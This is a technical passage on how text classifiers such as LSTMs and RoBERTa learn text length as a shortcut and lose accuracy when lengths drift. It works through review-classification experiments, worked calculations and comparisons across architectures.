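Exposure also depends on whether the model uses the artefact. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on the sentence pairs of MNLI, then removed suspicious patterns from the text while keeping its meaning. Of ten patterns that correlated with a class, nine influenced BERT's predictions and six influenced RoBERTa's. The patterns associated with contradiction that BERT exploited did not affect RoBERTa. If people began to write contradictions differently, the BERT classifier would probably lose more accuracy than the RoBERTa one, although both learned from the same data.

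### Four ways the lengths can move

Consider a classifier that uses nothing but length, and one of the pairs of classes from the random-sequence experiment, with mean lengths of 10 and 20 tokens and standard deviations of 2 and 4. If the classes are equally common, the length term is

−0.69 + (3L² − 40L) / 32

The best rule assigns texts shorter than about 13.9 tokens to class 0 and longer ones to class 1. It classifies 97.3% of class 0 and 93.7% of class 1 correctly, or 95.5% overall. The LSTM of Baillargeon and colleagues reached 95% on such sequences, so it must have learned something close to this cut-off.

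The next table shows how the rule performs if the lengths later change. The last column gives the accuracy of the best length rule for the new lengths.

| Pattern | Class 0, mean (standard deviation) | Class 1, mean (standard deviation) | Cut-off still at 13.9 | Best new length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 (2) | 20 (4) | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Common growth, 4 tokens | 14 (2) | 24 (4) | 73% | 95.5% |
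| Common growth, 10 tokens | 20 (2) | 30 (4) | 50% | 95.5% |
| Convergence | 20 (4) | 20 (4) | 50% | 50% |
| Reversal | 20 (4) | 10 (2) | 4.5% | 95.5% |

These figures are calculations. A real LSTM might not apply such a sharp cut-off, and its count might behave differently at lengths that were not in the training data.

In *common growth*, every text gets longer by the same amount. Four extra tokens push more than half of class 0 over the cut-off, while accuracy on class 1 rises to 99%. With ten extra tokens, the classifier assigns nearly every text to class 1, and its accuracy is about 50% because half the texts belong to that class. If class 1 made up only 5% of texts, as catastrophic claims might, the best cut-off before drift would be about 15.8 tokens, and growth of ten tokens would reduce accuracy to about 7%. Shrinkage does less damage than growth in the balanced example. Losing four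 tokens per text would reduce accuracy only to 85%, because class 1 lengths are more spread out and fewer of them lie just above the cut-off.

When texts in both classes grow longer by the same amount, the overlap between their length distributions does not change. A developer who recalculated the overlap on recent texts would find no difference, even though the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 73%. Length is still as informative as before, and raising the cut-off by four tokens would restore the lost accuracy.

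In *convergence*, the two classes become similar in length, so no length cut-off helps to tell them apart. Baillargeon and colleagues in effect tested this with Amazon reviews. They trained an LSTM without the shorter negative and the longer positive reviews, and it got only 53.2% right on the full range of reviews, where the median lengths of the two classes are 90 and 79 tokens. About half of these reviews follow the length pattern the LSTM had learned and half go against it, so one would expect a result near 50%. They concluded that some of the predictive power had moved from content to length.

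*Reversal*, in which the classes swap lengths, turns nearly every correct answer from a classifier that relies on length into a wrong one. Researchers like it as a test because it most clearly separates these classifiers from those that don't rely on length, but a complete reversal is probably rare in practice. Common growth, in which texts in both classes get longer, requires only a new template or a higher word limit.

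If the lengths do not change, accuracy stays at 95.5% and nothing reveals how the classifier works. Some changes even improve accuracy. For example, it would rise to 98.7% if only the texts in class 1 became ten tokens longer.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target during training but none in deployment. Of the four patterns, only convergence fits this definition. After common growth or reversal, length still carries information about the target, but the classifier uses it incorrectly.

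### Covariate shift or concept drift?

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, explains mathematically why a change in text length can count as both covariate shift and concept drift. If the full text always determines the class, P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 for every text and cannot change, so any change in the data counts as covariate shift. Reducing the text to a summary, such as its length, can turn that covariate shift into concept drift. Tasche proves that a summary preserves covariate shift under every possible change in the mix of texts if and only if it retains everything the full input reveals about the class. (The result excludes changes that introduce kinds of text absent from the old data.) A word count does not meet this condition unless the rest of the content adds no information about the class. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) describes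 the same problem in terms of features. Under covariate shift, the relation between the variables that determine the class and all other variables can change arbitrarily, which also changes those other variables' correlation with the class.

If content is ambiguous, the length drift is concept drift even when X is the whole text. In the example with mean lengths of 10 and 14 tokens, a 15-token text whose content favours neither class has a length term of 15 − 12 = 3, so it belongs to class 1 with a probability of 95%. After the classes swap lengths, that probability falls to 5%. P(Y|X) has changed for this text, so no classifier with fixed weights can predict its more likely class in both periods.

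Most collections contain both clear and ambiguous texts. A change in length is covariate shift for the clear texts and concept drift for the ambiguous ones, so whether the change in the whole collection is called covariate shift or concept drift depends on how many texts are ambiguous.

*What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining when P(Y|X) changes, and reweighting the old data or collecting more when only P(X) changes. According to the paper, retraining in the second case wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less reliable. A classifier that relies on length does not fit this scheme well. Its errors look like those of concept drift, which suggests retraining, and retraining on recent texts would raise its accuracy. But if the classes still differ in length, the new model may learn a new length cut-off, which the next change would invalidate.

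### Three origins of the artefact

The events that can break the link between length and class depend on how the link arose. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins. The insurance examples here are illustrations, not documented cases.

The class may produce the artefact. Once an insurer has marked a claim as catastrophic, its rules may require staff to record every phone call, which makes the file longer. A change in the rules or the software would change file lengths without changing the claims.

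A common cause may produce both. Suppose that one office handles serious injuries and that its staff happen to write long notes. Neither the class nor the length causes the other, but they go together because both depend on the office. Three kinds of event could disturb this link:

- The office adopts a shorter style. Length then no longer identifies the office, but the claims it handles are as serious as before.
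- The office starts to take minor claims. Now the relation between the office and the class has changed, so a model that had learned to recognise the office from the wording of its notes would fail as well.
- The office receives a larger share of all claims and otherwise works as before. The meaning of a long file can still change, because long files are now more likely to come from this office.

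If nobody recorded which office wrote each file, the data alone cannot show that the underlying mechanism stayed the same. Barboza and colleagues make this point about unobserved common causes in general.

Finally, the artefact may come from how someone selected the data. An insurer might delete bulky files on benign claims to save space but keep every catastrophic file. Long files in the remaining archive are then mostly catastrophic, even if the two kinds of claim were originally equally long. Baillargeon and colleagues created their artefact in the Amazon reviews by this kind of selection. Such a link is absent from the first day of use, without any later event to break it, because incoming claims have not passed through the selection.

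Grunenwald and colleagues built all three origins into three collections of texts, then reversed the artefact in the test data. Their classifier was a pretrained transformer with a newly trained final layer. They wanted to evaluate a training method, invariant risk minimization, but they also report how ordinary training fared. Each cell gives its accuracy on data like the training data and after the reversal:

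| Origin | Book reviews, helpful or not | News articles, four topics | Film plots, thriller or romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the class | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Common cause | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

In the first two rows, the artefact was inserted words. In the selection row, it was text length for the news articles and film plots, and the star rating for the book reviews. For the plots, the team kept mostly long romances and short thrillers for training, and tested on short romances and long thrillers. The fall from 79% to 21% confirms that length can badly mislead a classifier of real texts, even one that is not recurrent. The news classifier lost much less, possibly because the topic of a news article is easier to recognise from its words. The rows do not show which origin is most harmful, because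 the strength of the artefact varied between them.

### Is length a legitimate feature?

Length predicts the class, so a developer might reasonably object to calling its use a failure. The log-odds formula supports the objection, since a classifier that ignores a feature is less accurate than it could be while that feature stays informative. Hermann and colleagues account for this by measuring bias only as reliance on the shortcut beyond the optimal amount.

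Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists several definitions in use. Under a causal definition, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the class is not causal, so it becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. Under a definition from robustness research, it is a feature that small, deliberate changes to the input can exploit. Length would often meet the second definition even without drift, because anyone can pad a text. Baillargeon and colleagues' warning about drift is closer to the causal definition.

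On that view, whether length is legitimate depends on how stable its link with the class is, and a rough calculation shows how stable it must be. In the example with means of 10 and 14 tokens, using length raised accuracy from 90% to 93%. If the lengths of both classes later converged on a mean of 12, the classifier that used length would fall to 79%, while one that used only content would stay at 90%. Using length therefore gains 3 points while the old lengths hold but loses 11 once they converge, so it is worthwhile only if the old lengths hold at least about four fifths of the time. If the risk were that the lengths would reverse rather than converge, they would have to hold about 93% of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that nobody corrects the classifier in the meantime.

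*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that developers need not discard unstable features if they can adjust how the classifier uses them. In one of its experiments, a stable feature is right 75% of the time in every dataset, while an unstable one is right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in another and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 9.9% test accuracy, and methods that used only the stable feature reached about 75%. The paper's own method reached 89% without new labels. It used the stable feature to guess the classes of the test examples, then learned from those guesses that the unstable feature now usually indicated the opposite class.

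For text length, this would mean building a content classifier that does not depend on length, then using its predictions on recent texts to update the length term. The content classifier would also have to give accurate probabilities, and the paper describes the need for such a predictor as perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice. An insurer that sets its own note-taking rules at least knows when to make the update, but a company that buys a classifier trained on another firm's files may not know that the classifier has a length term.

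## Testing a classifier on shifted text lengths

The accuracies under drift in the last section were calculated for classifiers with known rules. Nobody can determine a trained network's rule by inspecting it, so to learn how it would respond to drift, we have to test it on texts whose lengths don't follow the pattern in the training data. Baillargeon and colleagues built such tests from Amazon product reviews, which an LSTM had to classify as negative or positive.

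### The Amazon review experiment

The reviews come from a public collection of 34.7 million, written over 18 years. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) kept only reviews of 100 to 1,014 characters, or roughly 20 to 200 words. It counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. It drew 1.8 million reviews of each class for training and 200,000 of each for testing.

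Length says little about the class in these reviews. The median negative review has 90 tokens and the median positive one 79. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Reducing Sequence Length Learning Impacts on Transformer Models*, the first version of their study of Transformers, put the length overlap at about 92%, which implies a length-only ceiling of about 54%. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore had to create the artefact before they could test for it. They proceeded as follows:

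1. They removed every negative review with fewer than 90 tokens and every positive review with more than 79 from the training set. Because these limits are the medians, about half of each class remained, and the two classes no longer had any length in common.
2. They trained one LSTM on this altered set and another on the full set. Both had the same design as the LSTM in the random-sequence experiment.
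3. They tested both on four sets of reviews.

| Test set | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All lengths | All lengths |
| Gap test | 90 tokens or more | Up to 79 tokens |
| Reverse test | Up to 89 tokens | 80 tokens or more |
| Edited reverse test | Those of the reverse test, lengthened | Those of the reverse test, shortened |

The gap test contains only *aligned* reviews, whose lengths fit the pattern of the altered training set, and the reverse test contains all the others. For the edited test, the team cut the long positive reviews short and appended a second copy of the text to each short negative one. This brought the lengths into line with the training pattern without adding any information. These are the accuracies:

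| Training set | Original test | Gap test | Reverse test | Edited reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Altered | 53.2% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 90.4% |

### What each comparison rules out

The fall from 94.7% to 53.2% on the original test is the hardest result to interpret because it has two possible causes, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne point out for the same kind of test. The network may never have learned to handle short complaints or long praise, since the altered training set contained neither, or it may have learned to classify texts by length.

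The altered classifier scores 100.0% on the gap test, 4.9 points above the classifier trained on the full set, so it looks like the better one. A developer whose collection had contained this length gap from the start would have seen only that score. Baillargeon and colleagues warn that such a score also makes comparisons between different kinds of classifier unfair. The score is suspiciously high because the other classifier gets about 5% of the same reviews wrong, and some of those are presumably ambiguous or carry the wrong star rating. The labels of such reviews can be predicted from length but not from the words. The score also shows how precisely an LSTM can count in real text, since it had to tell reviews of 79 tokens from reviews of 90 and made at most about 100 mistakes in some 200,000 reviews.

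The altered classifier scored 7.0% on the reverse test. If it had merely learned too little, it would have scored around 50%, so it must have learned a rule that gives the wrong label for most of these reviews. The reverse reviews are not unusually difficult, because the classifier trained on the full set labels 94.1% of them correctly.

Baillargeon and colleagues raise one remaining alternative to length, which is that the reverse reviews might differ from the training reviews in content. Long complaints may tell the story of a purchase, while short ones give a blunt verdict. If long praise also tends to tell a story, a network that had learned to treat stories as negative would fail the reverse test without using length.

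The edited reverse test is the decisive control because it changes the lengths and keeps the reviews. A doubled complaint has the same words in the same proportions, so a network that had failed because of the content should still fail. Instead, editing raised the altered classifier's accuracy from 7.0% to 90.4%. Each class makes up about half of the set, so accuracy on each must have risen from at most 14% to at least 80%. The argument is slightly weaker for the positive reviews because shortening them might have removed misleading passages, which doubling a complaint could not do.

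The other LSTM's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.8%, which rules out the alternative explanation that the editing made the reviews easier to classify.

The editing probably did not make every review long enough. Appending one copy brings a negative review to 90 tokens only if it had at least 45, and the shortest reviews in the collection have about 20. A length rule would still classify these as positive after doubling. If reviews that stayed too short account for all the remaining errors, about one negative review in ten must have fewer than 45 tokens, which is plausible. The 90.4% may therefore understate how closely the classifier follows length.

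The altered classifier's 7.0% could come from some remaining use of content or from a pure length rule. The reverse test includes reviews of both classes with 80 to 89 tokens, a range absent from the altered training set. If the network's cut-off falls at 85, it correctly classifies positive reviews of 80 to 84 tokens and negative ones of 85 to 89. If each of these ten lengths accounts for about 0.7% of each class, which is reasonable when most reviews have 20 to 200 tokens, the rule gets 7% of the reverse test right. When Baillargeon and Lamontagne later divided the reviews at a single length, leaving no shared range, the Transformer RoBERTa scored 0.0% on the reverse test.

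The original test result also fits a pure length rule, since 53.2% is just below the length-only ceiling. Nearly all of the predictive power therefore seems to have moved to length, whereas Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that only some of it had.

### Accuracy as the lengths drift

The gap and reverse scores are enough to estimate how a classifier would perform on any mixture of the two kinds of review. Let w be the share of incoming reviews that are aligned, G the accuracy on aligned reviews and R the accuracy on all others. Every review belongs to one group or the other, so overall accuracy is the weighted average

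A(w) = wG + (1 − w)R

For the two classifiers this gives

A_altered(w) = 7.0 + 93.0w

A_full(w) = 94.1 + 1.0w

with accuracy in per cent and w between 0 and 1.

The formula can be checked on the original test set. Its reviews were not selected by length, and the limits of 79 and 90 tokens are the medians of the two classes, so w should be about 0.50. The formula then predicts 53.5% for the altered classifier, and the measured score is 53.2%. An exact match requires w = 0.497. For the classifier trained on the full set, the formula predicts 94.6% and the measured score is 94.7%, a difference about the size of the rounding errors. For a third LSTM, trained on the altered set with a penalty on large weights, it predicts 76.7% and the measured score is 76.6%.

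This table gives the predicted accuracy as fewer and fewer reviews follow the old length pattern:

| Aligned share | Altered training | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| 0% | 7.0% | 94.1% |

The slope of each line, G − R, measures how much the classifier depends on the length pattern. It is 93 points for the altered classifier and 1 point for the other, so each ten-point fall in the aligned share lowers their accuracy by 9.3 and 0.1 points respectively. For the LSTM with the weight penalty, the slope is about 26 points. Baillargeon and Lamontagne use the same difference to compare classifiers.

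A small slope is harder to interpret. With about 200,000 reviews in each test set, a one-point difference is far too large to be sampling error. The classifier trained on the full set may make slight use of length, which would be sensible because length does carry a little information. Or the reverse reviews may be slightly harder to judge from their words. A developer who finds a five-point slope in another classifier will face the same ambiguity, and will need a reference classifier trained without the length gap to measure how much of the slope comes from the difficulty of the texts.

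The two lines cross where

7.0 + 93.0w = 94.1 + 1.0w

which gives w = 87.1 / 92.0, or about 0.95. The altered classifier is the better choice only as long as fewer than about one review in 19 goes against the old pattern. Suppose that the aligned share falls steadily from 100% to 50% over a year. The altered classifier loses nearly four points a month, drops behind the other in the second month, and ends the year little better than a coin toss.

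This assumes that G and R stay fixed while w changes. They do if drift alters only how many aligned and non-aligned reviews arrive, and each group keeps the same mix of lengths, classes and topics. Real drift can also change the mix within a group. If positive reviews grow by only a few tokens, many of the newly non-aligned ones will have 80 to 89 tokens. The altered classifier still gets some reviews of that length right, so R will be higher than 7%. If positive reviews grow to 150 tokens, R may be close to zero.

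G and R are also averages over the two classes. If only the positive reviews grow longer, every additional non-aligned review is positive, and what matters is the accuracy on non-aligned positive reviews. A more careful version of the formula treats each class y separately:

A = Σ P(y) [w_y G_y + (1 − w_y) R_y]

where P(y) is the share of texts in class y and the other symbols have the same meaning as before within that class. Using it requires accuracies for each class, which Baillargeon and colleagues do not report. A developer who runs the same test could easily record them.

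### A complete and artificial separation

The altered training set is an extreme case because length predicted the class perfectly, so training had no error left to reduce by learning content. The benign and catastrophic insurance files that prompted the research had very different average lengths, but they probably included some long benign files and some short catastrophic ones, which would contradict the length rule during training.

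In their experiment with film plots, Grunenwald and colleagues used only plots from the shortest and longest quarters of the collection. They made 70% of the plots aligned in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, so about one training plot in five went against the pattern. The classifier still got only 21% of the non-aligned test plots right, averaged over three runs.

That figure depends heavily on the quality of the labels. In the runs the team used to choose settings, ordinary training reached 54% on non-aligned plots when all the training labels were correct, 38% when a tenth were wrong, 20% when a fifth were wrong and 13% when a quarter were wrong. Partial separation with clean labels is still damaging, since 54% is barely better than guessing, but the result is far above the 7% in the Amazon experiment. The slope for a real collection could lie anywhere between the two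 Amazon values, so the developer has to measure it.

### One run of each classifier

Baillargeon and colleagues give one figure for each test and mention no repeated runs. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a second run produces a somewhat different network. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five runs on each of several language tasks. The standard deviation of the accuracy was about 0.3 points on QQP, which has a large dataset, but 3.6 points on the reasoning task COPA. The Amazon experiment used around 1.8 million training reviews, which might suggest that its results would also vary little between runs.

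Scores on shifted tests can vary far more between training runs than scores on ordinary tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the Transformer BERT 100 times on the same large set of sentence pairs. On ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object had changed places. If a doctor visited a lawyer, for example, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. The worst model got none of these pairs right and the best got 66.2%, because the training data did not determine how to treat such pairs and each run produced a model that treated them differently.

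Another run of the Amazon experiment could likewise score well above 7% on the reverse test, but this would change the practical conclusion little. Even if R were 50%, the break-even point would only move from 0.95 to 0.90, so the altered classifier would still lose its advantage once one review in ten went against the pattern.

It is more troubling that Baillargeon and Lamontagne report exactly the same scores for RoBERTa as the LSTM achieved on the same three tests, although the two studies divided the reviews at different lengths. Both models score 94.7%, 95.1% and 94.1% after training on the full set of Amazon reviews, and 53.2%, 100% and 7% after training on reviews with no length overlap. Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not explain the match, and the later version of their study gives 0% in place of the 7%. Two such different networks are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the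 scores of at least one of them need confirming. The RoBERTa study has no counterpart to the 90.4% on edited reviews.

### A fixed partition in place of time

The reverse test shows what would happen if the relation between length and class changed and the reviews stayed otherwise the same, which makes the cause of the errors clear. It does not represent a later period, because Baillargeon and colleagues divided the reviews by length and ignored their dates.

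Researchers who study text streams simulate time more directly, because real examples with a known date of change are scarce. Garcia and colleagues reviewed the field and found that only two of 48 papers mentioned datasets with labelled drifts, and one of the two had generated its drifts artificially. *Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams* (Garcia, Koerich and colleagues, 2024) offers four ways to produce drifts. The first swaps the classes at a chosen point in the stream, so that five-star reviews count as one-star reviews. The second moves every class up by one. The third replaces adjectives with their opposites but keeps the label, so that "good prices and friendly service" becomes bad prices and unfriendly service in a review still labelled positive. The fourth leaves out whole years, which creates a sudden change in how people write.

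The team applied these methods to streams of 200,000 Yelp and Airbnb reviews, with changes either after 50,000 reviews or at three points. They tested classifiers that kept learning as reviews arrived. Accuracy fell after each drift, and the team compared how quickly the classifiers recovered. None of the four methods targets length. Exchanging the classes or reversing the adjectives also changes the correct label for a given text, so a classifier that relies entirely on content fails along with one that relies on a shortcut. Such a stream tests recovery but does not distinguish the two classifiers, as the reverse test does.

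A researcher could combine the approaches by arranging the Amazon reviews in a stream and lowering the aligned share at a chosen moment, either all at once for sudden drift or gradually for gradual drift. For a classifier with fixed weights, the result could be calculated from A(w) without running the stream. Running it would be informative for a classifier that continues to learn, since the classifier might start relying on content or might just learn the new length pattern. Tests on texts in their true order, like those of Holzinger and Colletti, include every change that actually occurred, but they do not separate the effect of length from the effects of other changes.

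## Whether other architectures have the same weakness

The film-plot classifier of Grunenwald and colleagues also relied on length, although it was a Transformer. An LSTM's memory cell can count, which may contribute to the problem, but replacing the LSTM would not necessarily solve it.

A Transformer processes all the tokens of a text together in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text. The weights, which the layer computes from the tokens' vectors, always add up to 1. No state passes from one token to the next, so the network has no cell to increment.

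### RoBERTa on separated lengths

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested RoBERTa, a Transformer pretrained on a large body of general text, on four datasets. Two contain Amazon and Yelp reviews labelled negative or positive. The other two contain sentence pairs. Pairs in MNLI (short for MultiNLI) are labelled with the three inference classes, and pairs in QNLI are labelled by whether a sentence answers a question.

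The researchers altered each training set so that length alone determined the class. For the reviews, they kept only negative ones longer than a cut-off and positive ones shorter than it. The cut-off was 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp. In MNLI, they kept entailments of up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45 and contradictions of more than 45. In QNLI, they kept answered questions below a cut-off of 48 tokens and unanswered ones above it. They trained one model on each altered set and another on each full set. The gap and reverse tests again contain the examples that fit the length pattern and those that go against it.

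| Dataset | Full training, original test | Altered training, original test | Altered training, gap test | Altered training, reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.7% | 53.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Yelp | 97.6% | 56.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 34.1% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| QNLI | 91.4% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The models trained on the full sets scored within one point of their original-test accuracy on the gap and reverse tests, so neither test is unusually hard. On MNLI, the artefact raised accuracy on aligned examples from 82.1% to 100%.

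When a model scores 100% on aligned examples and 0% on the rest, its overall accuracy equals the share of aligned examples, which explains the original-test column. The Yelp classes overlap by about 88% in length, so a classifier that uses only length can reach at most 56% accuracy, which is what RoBERTa scored. On QNLI, RoBERTa scored below chance, presumably because the imposed pattern runs slightly against the natural one.

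The 13.3% on MNLI does not fit the other figures. The cut-offs divide the pairs into three groups of about equal size, so roughly a third of the test pairs should be aligned. If RoBERTa got all of those right and 13.3% of the rest, it would score about 42% on the original test. Its reported score is 34.1%, which is what a pure length rule would achieve. Either the team built the MNLI reverse test differently or one of the numbers is wrong, so the model may have relied on length as completely here as elsewhere.

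RoBERTa's pretraining did not protect it from this weakness. Baillargeon and Lamontagne cite work by Warstadt and colleagues, who found that RoBERTa comes to prefer linguistic features over surface features such as length if it is pretrained on enough text. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure how far a model would rely on length in a later classification task.

Three other models have the same weakness. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained these on the altered Yelp reviews: RoBERTa-large, which has more parameters than the base model; Electra, whose first stage of training used a different task; and BigBird, which can handle longer texts. All three scored 100% on the gap test and almost nothing on the reverse test. The paper gives the reverse scores, including a new one for the base model, as 0.001% to 0.023%. These are probably proportions, equivalent to 0.1% to 2.3%, because a score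 of 0.001% would mean one correct review in 100,000, and the test set is smaller than that.

### Partial overlap

Real classes usually overlap in length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also built training sets with intermediate degrees of overlap. They set a maximum length for the short class and a minimum for the long class. At 50% overlap on Yelp, for example, the short class kept reviews of fewer than 230 tokens and the long class kept those of more than 90. The first row is for the unaltered reviews:

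| Overlap in training | Amazon original | Amazon gap | Amazon reverse | Yelp original | Yelp gap | Yelp reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (Amazon), 88% (Yelp) | 95% | 95% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% | 77% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 98% | 38% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 60% | 99% | 15% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

As the overlap shrinks, the gap score rises and the reverse score falls sharply. On Amazon, the difference between them, called the slope, grows from 1 point to 20, 60, 84 and then 100. Even at 80% overlap, RoBERTa misclassifies nearly 25% of the non-aligned Amazon reviews, compared with about 6% after training on the full set.

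A simple rule comes close to these scores. Suppose that the classifier uses content for lengths that occur in both classes and goes by length alone everywhere else. Suppose also that the two classes were equally long to begin with, and that the limits remove a share q of each. The remaining lengths then overlap by

O = (1 − 2q) / (1 − q)

and a share 1 − 2q of the non-aligned reviews falls in the range that both classes occupy. At 50% overlap, q is one third, so a third of the non-aligned reviews are in that range. If the classifier gets 94% of these right and none of the others, it scores 31% on the reverse test. The same calculation gives 63% at 80% overlap and 13% at 25%. RoBERTa's Amazon scores were 38%, 77% and 15%, a little higher each time. Part of the difference comes from the simplification, since negative reviews are naturally somewhat longer and the limits therefore had to remove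 fewer reviews. RoBERTa may also have used some content at lengths where it did not need to.

At 80% overlap, the LSTM trained on random sequences scored 51%, hardly better than guessing. The difference from RoBERTa's result does not establish that RoBERTa is more susceptible, because the two experiments are not comparable. The main reason is that length can provide very different amounts of information about the class at the same overlap. The random sequences had mean lengths of 10 and 11 tokens, and no length determined the class. Even a sequence of 14 tokens had only a 71% probability of belonging to the longer class. In the Amazon training set with 80% overlap, every review of fewer than 40 tokens was positive and every review of more than 200 was negative. Perfect use of length would lower the log loss by about 0.03 for the random sequences, but by up to 0.14 for lengths divided as in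 the Amazon set.

The experiments also differ in scale and in what they measure. The LSTM had 10,000 training sequences, while the Amazon collection has 3.6 million training reviews before any removals. The LSTM's 51% is its accuracy on sequences with the training pattern of lengths, where no classifier could exceed about 60%, whereas RoBERTa's 77% is its accuracy on reviews that violate the pattern. A fair comparison would require training an LSTM on the same graded review sets, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

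The comparison shows a weakness of overlap as a warning sign. Baillargeon and colleagues set the danger threshold at 80% overlap, but a developer should also check whether some lengths occur almost exclusively in one class. An insurer that deletes its longest benign files would create that situation, possibly with an overlap well above 80%.

These Transformer results all come from single runs. This matters little for the scores of 100% and 0%, which recur across datasets and models. The intermediate reverse scores are less certain, given how much McCoy and colleagues' models differed on a shifted test. But the scores fall at every step in both sets of reviews, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The Yelp results deserve more weight than the Amazon ones because of the unexplained match between the Amazon baselines for RoBERTa and the LSTM.

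### Where a Transformer gets the length

To locate the problem, Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained three parts of RoBERTa separately on an altered training set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged each time. The three parts were the embeddings, which are the tables of vectors for tokens and positions; the 12-layer encoder, which contains the attention operations; and the classification head, which turns the encoder's output into a class.

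| Part trained | Original test | Gap test | Reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Classification head | 77% | 98% | 51% |

Training the encoder alone was enough to make the model depend completely on length. When only the classification head was trained, the encoder had never seen the altered reviews, but its output already contained enough information about length for the head to classify 98% of the aligned reviews correctly. The output also contained information about content, which is presumably why the head still classified half of the non-aligned reviews correctly.

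Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that the embeddings learned nothing, because position vectors seem an obvious place to store length. Their result does not rule out a role for these vectors. RoBERTa already has a different vector for each position before anyone trains it to classify, and the encoder can use those vectors without changing them. Every input ends with a special marker, so a layer that gives this marker a large weight receives the vector for the last position, which identifies the length of the text.

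Attention can also provide the length without any position vectors. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, construct a simple example. Suppose that the marker at the start of the text contributes the value 1 to an average and that every other token contributes 0. If attention gives all n tokens the same weight, 1/n, the average is

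(1/n) × 1 + (1/n) × 0 + … + (1/n) × 0 = 1/n

A text of 50 tokens gives a value of 0.02, and a text of 300 gives 0.0033. The next part of the layer can convert this value into the number of tokens, n, or apply a cut-off to it.

Their proof concerns Transformers in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the average reveals each token's position. RoBERTa attends to the whole text in both directions, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that such attention cannot recover token order by itself. But length does not depend on order, so averaging still gives 1/n for the whole text. Nobody has established which of these routes RoBERTa used in the review experiments.

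Large language models, which are also mostly Transformers, keep track of quantities like this. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model adds up token lengths to count characters, and confirmed this by intervening on its internal vectors. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a linear formula could estimate the number of items in a list from the internal vectors of six models, with typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items. Such estimates are often too imprecise for exact counting, but they would easily distinguish 50 notes from 300.

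### Newer recurrent designs

Recurrence itself has returned in newer designs such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Like the LSTM, they carry the past in a state of fixed size, so the cost of processing a text grows only in proportion to its length. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, describe the family that includes Mamba with the equation

h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

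A(x_t) works like the LSTM's forget gate, and B(x_t) is the new content. Neither depends on the previous state, so training is easier to parallelize. If A is 1 and B is the same small number for every token, the state grows by the same amount with each token and so acts as a token counter, as the LSTM's memory cell does.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that such networks can handle several artificial languages that require counting, including one made of equal runs of a's, b's and c's. When they trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols, it handled these languages perfectly at those lengths but did worse on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, where LSTMs remained perfect. As with the GRU, this limitation would offer little protection against the same weakness.

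Newer architectures appear to count poorly on other benchmarks. *xLSTM* (2024) includes a task called Majority Count, where a score of 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The best version of xLSTM scored 0.50, Mamba 0.45, an ordinary LSTM 0.33 and three versions of RWKV between 0.13 and 0.34. Llama, a Transformer, scored 0.13. *Tasklets* (2026) also found that counting is still hard for nearly all architectures. But a model that counts poorly can still use length as a shortcut, because the shortcut needs only a rough total. The Transformer had one of the lowest scores in the xLSTM comparison, yet Transformers relied completely on length in the review experiments.

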